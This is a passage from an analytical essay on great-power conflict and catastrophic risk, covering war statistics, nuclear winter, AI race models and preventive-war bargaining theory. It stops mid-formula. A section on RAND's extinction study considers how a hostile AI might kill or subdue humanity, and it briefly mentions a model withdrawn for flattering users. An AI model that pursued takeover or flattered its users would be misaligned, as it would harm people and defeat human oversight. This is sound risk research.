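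The converted curve has a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean because it is not visible in the record of past wars. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. The recorded average is too low because even two thousand years is too short to include the rare wars that would raise it most.

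Cirillo and Taleb's curve also implies that about one in 130 conflicts above the 145,000 cut-off would kill at least a tenth of humanity. They resampled their list many thousands of times, and the tail stayed about as heavy in more than 99% of cases, so the result doesn't depend on any single war. But it does depend on some questionable data. Scaling by population turns the 38 million deaths of the Three Kingdoms into about 1.4 billion, and it is hard to see why a series of wars in third-century China should count as evidence that a modern war could kill so many.

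### From 1% of humanity to all of it

Braumoeller used his own power-law fit to estimate the chance of wars larger than any in the data. He found that if states keep fighting about fifty wars a century, there is a 13% chance per century of at least one whose battle deaths exceed 1% of humanity, or about one in 360 for each war. Such a war would kill at least 70 million soldiers, more than four times as many as died in the Second World War.

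The same fit gives each war at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, or about 1.5% over fifty wars. Extinction would take more than a hundred times as many battle deaths as the first estimate assumes, but its chance is only about nine times lower. If total deaths were about four times battle deaths, as in the Second World War, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would involve 200 million battle deaths. The chance of such a war would be about one in 600 per war, or 8% over fifty wars.

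The 13% figure extrapolates modestly beyond the largest war on record. The extinction figure extrapolates to a war with almost 500 times as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and the data don't show whether the curve continues that far. The slope of 0.53 in the formula above has a margin of error of 0.07 either way, and within that margin the chance of extinction ranges from roughly one in 1,100 per war to one in 8,000. Other kinds of curve also fit past wars well, and most of them make wars far larger than the Second World War much less likely.

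Two features of Braumoeller's data suggest that 1.5% is too low. He counted only battle deaths, and if one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone. Much of his data also comes from the nineteenth century, when armies fought with horses and cannons.

On the other hand, a conventional war could hardly kill everyone. The armies would have to keep fighting, feeding themselves and finding the last survivors after most people in their own countries had died, and every government would have overwhelming reasons to stop long before then. Clare concludes that 1.5% is too high for this century. That seems right for conventional wars, but the curve is nearly irrelevant to other wars because the only nuclear attacks in the data came at the very end of the Second World War.

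The figure of fifty wars a century includes every small war between minor states. The great powers have larger armies and most of the world's nuclear warheads, so a war between them must be much more likely than the average war to become catastrophic. To say how much more likely, we have to look at what their weapons can do.

### Two thousand warheads

The review *Extinction of the human species* counts about 12,500 nuclear warheads in the world, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia has 5,889 of them and the United States 5,244. A typical modern warhead has a yield of about 300 kilotons, 15 to 20 times that of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A bomb 20 times as powerful destroys about seven times the area, so a modern warhead would not kill 15 to 20 times as many people.

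A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours. But blast, burns and radiation alone would be unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) involves 2,000 warheads. Each would have to kill 400,000 people on average to reach that total, about four to seven times the average toll of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. One modern warhead could kill that many in a crowded city. However, the attackers would aim many warheads at missile silos and bases, and the second or third warhead to hit a city would kill fewer people than the first.

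Whether a nuclear war becomes catastrophic in the sense used here therefore depends mostly on what happens afterwards, and above all on food.

### From fires to famine

Climate scientists warned in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. It requires a chain of events:

1. The flash of each explosion sets fire to whatever will burn, often kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking buildings open.
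2. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards.
3. Some of the soot reaches the stratosphere. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, rainfall changes within two weeks, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light.
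5. Harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. Hoarding and the collapse of trade make the shortages worse.

In the best-known estimate of the resulting famine, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) found that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The second figure is over 60% of humanity, far more than the explosions could kill directly. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is plausible after such a war but greatly affects the result.

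Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory dispute the early steps in this chain. In their model of a war between India and Pakistan, fires produced less soot and less of it reached the upper atmosphere, so the effects on climate were much milder. If they are right, too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a worldwide famine.

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review this research, but their 2025 report did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models, did not estimate how much cooling any of its scenarios would cause, and left out radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies assumed unrealistically large wars, with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads. Some also assumed that states would fire their whole arsenals, while the committee thinks about half is more likely. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National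 Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wants researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

The report finds the most uncertainty near the two ends of the chain. At the start, nobody has good data on how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much soot the fires would give off. Cities that burned in the past are a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Many studies assumed a height for the smoke instead of calculating it. At the end, the death toll depends on how governments, markets and frightened people behave. Each step takes its input from the one before, so the uncertainty accumulates.

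If the soot stays low, a war between the United States and Russia would probably kill several hundred million people at most. If it rises as Xia and colleagues expect, the war could kill most of humanity. Uncertainty about which is right is no reason to pick a number halfway between them. In a war where thousands of warheads explode and many of them hit cities, a reasonable person could put the chance of the second outcome anywhere from 10% to well over half.

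### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear weapons, and improvements in biotechnology will probably make them cheaper. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Leaks from research facilities killed dozens of people.

A state at war has good reason to avoid contagious weapons, since they could infect its own population. But a government might release one in desperation if it were about to lose, or it might lose control of its stocks in the chaos. AI could make such weapons more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quotes a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as finding that AI "has the potential to transform the design of synthetic pathogens". Humans would still have to oversee and carry out the attack it describes.

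### Would anyone survive?

The same RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could do it. The report assumes a determined attacker, so its findings on nuclear weapons also provide a useful upper limit on deaths in a war, where neither side is trying to kill everybody.

Michael Vermeer, who led the research, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not cause extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the most fuel-rich areas on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

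RAND took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The attacker would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves. A war is unlikely to include that step, because both governments would probably have collapsed by then.

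The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, attacked the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands had nine million people in 1940 and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and at any speed. This is a serious objection to RAND's conclusions about AI, but it barely weakens the finding that nuclear war alone would leave survivors.

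A better reason for caution is that RAND considered today's arsenals, which could change. A comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* points out that states could alter warheads to make their fallout last longer, although this would reduce the yield and be a large change in strategy. Arsenals could also grow again. China is already expanding its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has lapsed.

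### Could the survivors rebuild?

Some countries would have a much better chance than others. New Zealand, for example, is far from any likely target and exports a lot of food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* works out which hardy crops could feed its people through a nuclear winter if all trade stopped, even with Australia. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether foods such as seaweed could provide a balanced diet for the whole world after 150 million tonnes of soot had entered the upper atmosphere. That would depend on how much industry, energy and trade survived the war, and on governments making sensible decisions quickly.

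The survivors would then have to rebuild. Rebuilding after the Second World War cost trillions of dollars in today's money, including about $150 billion that the United States gave western Europe through the Marshall Plan. A much larger war could cost tens of trillions, with fewer undamaged economies to pay for it. If the war destroyed the industrial countries, the survivors would also have to preserve or relearn skills that now depend on millions of specialists.

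Clare guesses that humanity would eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation. Recovery might take centuries, and a smaller, poorer population would be more vulnerable to the next pandemic or famine. But New Zealand, much of South America and other places might keep their universities, farms and machines even if the war ruined the northern powers. One war seems unlikely to prevent recovery in all of them.

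But a war could do lasting damage even if the survivors rebuilt everything. A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The commenter worries more that destroying today's nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation, endanger the features of modern liberal democracy that we are lucky to have, and lead someone to release biological weapons just when defences against them had broken down. Nobody knows how to put a probability on these effects, but they are a more plausible way for a nuclear war to ruin humanity's long-term prospects than killing everyone.

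### Rarer but worse

Deterrence makes war less likely by making it more destructive, and 80,000 Hours notes that this could raise or lower the total risk. An example with invented numbers shows how easily it could raise it.

| | Older weapons | Newer weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war each year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that such a war becomes catastrophic | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of a catastrophic war each year | 0.02% | 0.1% |
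| Chance of any great-power war in a century | 87% | 39% |
| Chance of a catastrophic war in a century | 2% | 9.5% |

With the newer weapons, war is a quarter as frequent, but the yearly chance of a catastrophic war is five times higher. Most people living with these weapons would see a more peaceful world, and six centuries out of ten would pass without a great-power war.

A long peace should not reassure us much, because it is evidence for the second column, which is the more dangerous one. Suppose we began by thinking the two columns equally likely to describe our world. The chance of 80 years without a great-power war is 20% under the first and 67% under the second, so after 80 peaceful years we should be about 77% confident in the second.

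The 20% figure would follow if two in five great-power wars led to a large nuclear exchange and half of those exchanges caused a famine that killed a tenth of humanity. Two in five may be too high, since India and Pakistan fought in 1999 without using nuclear weapons. But the newer weapons make a catastrophic war more likely overall as long as more than 4% of great-power wars would be catastrophic. If only one in ten led to a large exchange, and half of those exchanges still caused such a famine, 5% would be catastrophic, and the yearly risk would still be slightly higher than with the older weapons.

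## Can rivalry raise catastrophic risk without a war?

Great powers can make a catastrophe more likely without fighting each other. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", distinguishes between a risk, such as an engineered pandemic, and a risk factor, which raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself. The idea comes from public health, where smoking is a risk factor and researchers can estimate how much illness would disappear if everyone quit. Ord makes the same kind of estimate for great-power war, and guesses that eliminating it might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century.

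These shares can overlap. If a catastrophe requires both a dangerous technology and a rivalry that makes people careless with it, removing either would prevent it. Adding Ord's tenth to a separate estimate of the risk from AI would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Clare describes three routes from great-power conflict to an existential catastrophe. Tension can make other dangers worse, even if no war follows. A war can cause the catastrophe directly. Or humanity can survive a war but be left weaker against another danger, such as a pandemic or a victorious dictatorship that nobody can remove.

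He thinks the third route adds little. He puts the chance of a permanent dictatorship at one in 10,000, multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world after a war by a 1% chance that its rule becomes permanent.

Clare left the first route out of his calculations because he was too unsure of its size, but it could easily be the largest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5% without rivalry and 6% with it. Rivalry would then add one percentage point of risk, twice as much as a 0.5% chance of a war that ends humanity's prospects.

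Tension also makes it harder for states to solve problems together. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022. China left climate talks with the United States to protest American diplomacy over Taiwan, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Two legacies of the Cold War

The number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, according to 80,000 Hours (other counts put the peak above 70,000). The superpowers never fought each other directly in that period, but each built more weapons because it feared the other, and today's arsenals are what remains of that competition. The weapons were dangerous even in peacetime because false alarms and military accidents happened regularly, and leaders were more likely to interpret these incidents as hostile acts when relations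 were bad.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even clearer case of danger without war. Soviet leaders wanted a military advantage over their rivals, so they continued the programme for decades after the 1972 convention banned it, even though the convention was designed to protect everyone, including Soviet citizens. They never used the weapons in combat, but the leaks from their research facilities could have started a pandemic.

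The Biological Weapons Convention still did some good. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the norm against biological weapons at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorist groups (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

### Racing to the precipice

Rivals may also take fewer precautions with a new technology because they want to get it first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

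c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, the teams have similar skills, and taking risks is the best way to get ahead.

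Consider two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its payoff becomes

0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The other team then has a reason to cut its own precautions, and so on. They stop at s = 0.5, where each has a payoff of 0.25 and would get only 0.24 by dropping to 0.4. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed safe.

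The same reasoning works for any number of teams. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to the team than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and making those wins less safe costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means more danger.

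The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If it were any safer, the second-best team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster in five cases.

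| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Lower enmity also reduces risk in every row. Adding teams usually raises risk, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak.

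These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure e or µ for real AI developers. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. If nobody knows how to do that, even teams that trust each other could cause a disaster.

### When rivals can respond

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

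If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without any government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, a risk could be far too high for society and still too low to stop them from racing.

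In the later model, knowing rivals' strength makes the world safer, the reverse of the 2013 result. A firm that can hide its progress has time to build a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. Teams that choose only once use knowledge of a rival's strength just to decide how much to gamble, but teams that choose repeatedly can also use it to notice if the rival breaks a truce. Real developers release new models several times a year, so the later model seems closer to reality, at least until one developer gains a lead that the others can't answer.

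*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game with a similar pattern. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the game and describes its rules. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step at a cost, and unsafe development, which moves them forward one and a half steps. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader wins a prize. The more often a company chooses unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything at the end.

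Suppose each of the two companies must either always play safe or always cut corners. If always cutting corners brings less than about a 52% chance of ruin, the only equilibrium is for both to do it. Above 92%, both play safe, and between those figures either outcome is stable. In the experiment, falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. Ruin in this game hits only the company that took the risks, whereas real developers would share a disaster with everyone else, so they have even less reason to be careful.

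Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might raise the risk of catastrophe. The paper considers three companies developing AI that starts out able to automate programming and ends up better than human scientists in every field. If they race, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for the three companies together, development takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

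The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The fall to 4% depends on safety research continuing while AI capabilities are held back, and on each year of that research cutting the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety researchers can't make much progress until they have more advanced AI to study, slowing down will achieve much less.

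Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for first place, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. The contest's share falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. Publishing every discovery immediately would in principle remove both problems, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would expose it to the full danger. But companies would publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

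### Have AI companies loosened their safeguards?

There is already some evidence that competition has led AI companies to spend less time on safety testing. Brundage notes that around 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing methods explain part of the change, but companies kept releasing models with faults that were easy to find, which suggests that better methods don't explain all of it. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that was too flattering to users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did.

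Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new policy is more flexible (Anthropic, 2026). Part of the reasoning was that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

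We would expect this from the models, though companies may find it convenient to blame their rivals for decisions they wanted to make anyway. Anthropic's defence, quoted from its policy in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan agrees that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But in Gan's model, rivals partly slow down in response, so pausing alone still makes the industry somewhat safer.

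Competition has not eliminated safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for risk reports and outside reviewers. Such company frameworks also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which apply to competitors too. These laws could eventually reduce the pressure to cut corners, but only if they are strict enough.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. If the competitors would prefer to move more slowly, competition is probably part of the reason they don't.

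The American government has mostly chosen speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls on each model, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The audits may catch some failures, but, as Gan points out, the accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains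 as much from hurrying as it did before.

### Three dangers of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American attempt to beat China to superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. First, the United States might lose the race. Second, the race might provoke a war by encouraging states to automate military decisions, making it harder to tell who is stronger, and raising fears that a rival is about to pull ahead. Third, humanity might lose control of AI, and it would then hardly matter which country had built it.

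They consider the third danger the worst. A race would leave less time to work out how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, and would draw money and researchers away from the problem. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

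That attitude could amount to an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model. If we extend their formula for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, increasing enmity from 1 to 2 raises the risk with two teams from 50% to 75%.

The first danger is a weaker argument against racing than the other two, because a country that stays out of a race can also fall behind. This danger counts against racing only if American restraint would make China less likely to race. The second and third dangers don't depend on who wins.

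### The case for staying ahead

Some people think losing the race to an authoritarian state would be worse. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He recommended that the United States build a large lead, so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

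The 2013 model supports part of this argument. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so a team that is further ahead can take more precautions. But the lead has to come from greater skill, because a country that gets ahead by taking fewer precautions has already given up the safety it wanted from the lead. The lead also has to last, and RAND researchers cited by Brundage found that AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled hackers working for other states.

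Rendall and colleagues take the fear of permanent dictatorship seriously but doubt that an American monopoly would prevent it, since the monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. They add that the plan works only if China doesn't attack before it falls too far behind, and if the American government uses its lead to make AI safer. They think the present administration has shown little interest in doing so.

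Whether racing is worth it depends on how much it changes the chances of permanent dictatorship and extinction, and how bad each would be. If permanent dictatorship were half as bad as extinction, racing would have to lower the chance of dictatorship by more than two percentage points for every point it added to the chance of extinction. Nobody has good estimates of either change. A smaller lead in a slower race might provide much of the same protection against dictatorship with less risk of losing control, so the case for staying ahead doesn't necessarily justify going as fast as possible.

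### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. China does not seem, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has loosened its export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes this story.

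This is reasonable evidence against an all-out race, but public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes. The Soviet Union also appeared to be complying while it ran its biological weapons programme. Companies can also race when governments don't. The competition that shortened safety tests and led Anthropic to drop its promise was mostly between American firms, and it would continue even if China stopped competing.

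If China isn't racing, American leaders may start the race they fear by acting as if it were. Chinese leaders can't be sure that an American sprint is only defensive, so they would have good reason to start their own. Evidence about China's intentions is therefore unusually valuable.

### Can competition pay for defences?

Clare points out that tension can also lead states to invest in defensive technology, which would help against accidents as well as attacks. For example, a state that fears biological weapons might develop better vaccines and ways of detecting new diseases. If such defences prevented more disasters than the rivalry caused, a tense world could be safer than a calm one. The Cold War gives little reason to expect this, since it left behind thousands of warheads and no reliable defence against them.

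Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could be safer if rivals could see each other's progress. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when states can't tell how advanced their rivals are and assume the worst. Getting through it quickly would leave less time for mistakes, and very capable AI could then help leaders predict how an adversary would react to their decisions. But Kreps accepts that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Her argument works best in a race that is fast and open, but a fast race gives the leading states more reason to hide what they are doing.

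Rivals can share some defences without ending their rivalry. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI too, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its systems. But permissive action links don't make warheads more powerful, while a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful, which gives its inventors a reason to keep it to themselves.

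## Could AI give a state a reason to attack before its rival grows stronger?

A state that is losing an AI race might attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. But fear of falling behind doesn't fully explain such a war, because both sides could usually do better by making a deal. The risk therefore depends partly on whether AI would make a deal harder to reach.

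### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war that gives it an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. Real wars cost a great deal, so there should be many bargains that both sides prefer to fighting, yet states still go to war.

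Some leaders are irrational, and others start wars whose harms fall on their citizens. Fearon accepts both explanations but asks whether two rational states could still end up at war. He finds two main ways this could happen. First, each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. If both states in the example feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Second, the states may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side can't bind itself to keep the bargain once it has grown stronger.

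Fearon thinks preventive war comes from a commitment problem. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, when it is weaker, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. The rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate in return for peace now, but there is no world government to hold it to that promise.

### A bargain in two periods

A simplified version of Fearon's model has a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 0.7 and then holds the prize in both periods. The war costs it 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so fighting is worth

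0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

If the declining state chooses peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival concedes only as much as the declining state could expect to gain by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, that is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 over the two periods, which is less than the expected value of attacking now, so the declining state attacks.

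The table compares this case with a smaller loss of power and with a costlier war.

| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the second row, the declining state could still get 0.4 in the second period, so peace is the better choice. In the third row, war is as destructive as a nuclear war might be, so the declining state does better by not fighting, even though it gets nothing in the second period. With these numbers, it attacks only if its later chance of winning and its losses from the war would both be below 0.4.

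In the first row, both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state could commit to giving up 0.3 of the prize in the second period. The declining state would get 1.3, compared with 1.2 from war. The rising state would get 0.7, compared with 0.4 from war after subtracting an assumed loss of 0.2 from the fighting. But once the rising state was strong, it would have no reason to hand over the 0.3, and both states know this from the start.

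The reassuring result in the third row depends on the rising state being unable to take more than the prize. If it could also demand the other state's independence, it could leave that state no better off than fighting a desperate war at bad odds, which is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Peace would then be worth at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 from fighting now. The prospect of a very destructive war therefore does much less to deter a preventive attack when a state fears for its survival, unless that state expects its nuclear weapons to protect it later as well.

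Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power cause all the commitment problems that Fearon described. A slow decline is less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their bargain gradually.

### How fast could AI shift power?

The largest possible shift would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leader would need to keep this position indefinitely. To use it against a nuclear power, the leader would also have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. They think it is far from clear that AI will ever make such an advantage possible, but a frightened rival might attack even if it doesn't.

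AI could change military technology very quickly if it speeds up research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, which would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve missile submarines of a new class. Before the last one was deployed, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a weapon could become outdated before its owner had finished building it.

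A small lead in AI might also grow by itself, because AI helps develop better AI. Patell and Guest give this as one reason the United States might get powerful AI well before anyone else.

There are good reasons to expect a slower shift. In a newer essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He also doubts that faster economic growth would help much against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time.

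So AI could improve extremely fast while military power shifted slowly. A leader who expects to be somewhat weaker in ten years is in the second row of the table, where peace is still worth more than war. The first row applies only if one side can turn AI into usable weapons before the other can copy or counter them. Cyberattacks are the most worrying possibility because software doesn't have to be built in a factory.

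Taiwan creates a related problem because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. States find it especially hard to bargain over things that would strengthen one of them in later bargaining. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The United States could have the same fear about an agreement that gave China control of Taiwan's chip factories.

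### AI strength is hard to count

AI is much harder to measure than the missile silos that each side could photograph from space during the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Pruet and colleagues point out that many models can solve much harder problems when they have more computing power to reason with, so a test that gives them little of it may badly underestimate them. One side could also secretly break into the other's military networks before a war, leaving its rival far too confident.

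The two sides might be unable to correct each other's mistakes. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan couldn't change their minds just by saying its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Cyberweapons are an extreme case, because showing a rival the flaw you intend to exploit lets it fix the flaw.

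The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that both contribute to a significant risk of war, especially the commitment problem. The essay seems right that both raise the risk, but it overlooks that uncertainty can also keep a state from starting a preventive war.

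Suppose the declining state thinks there is a chance q that its odds will fall from 0.7 to 0.2, and a chance of 1 − q that they won't change. If they don't change, its rival will have to concede 0.5 in the second period. Peace is then worth up to

1 + 0.5 × (1 − q),

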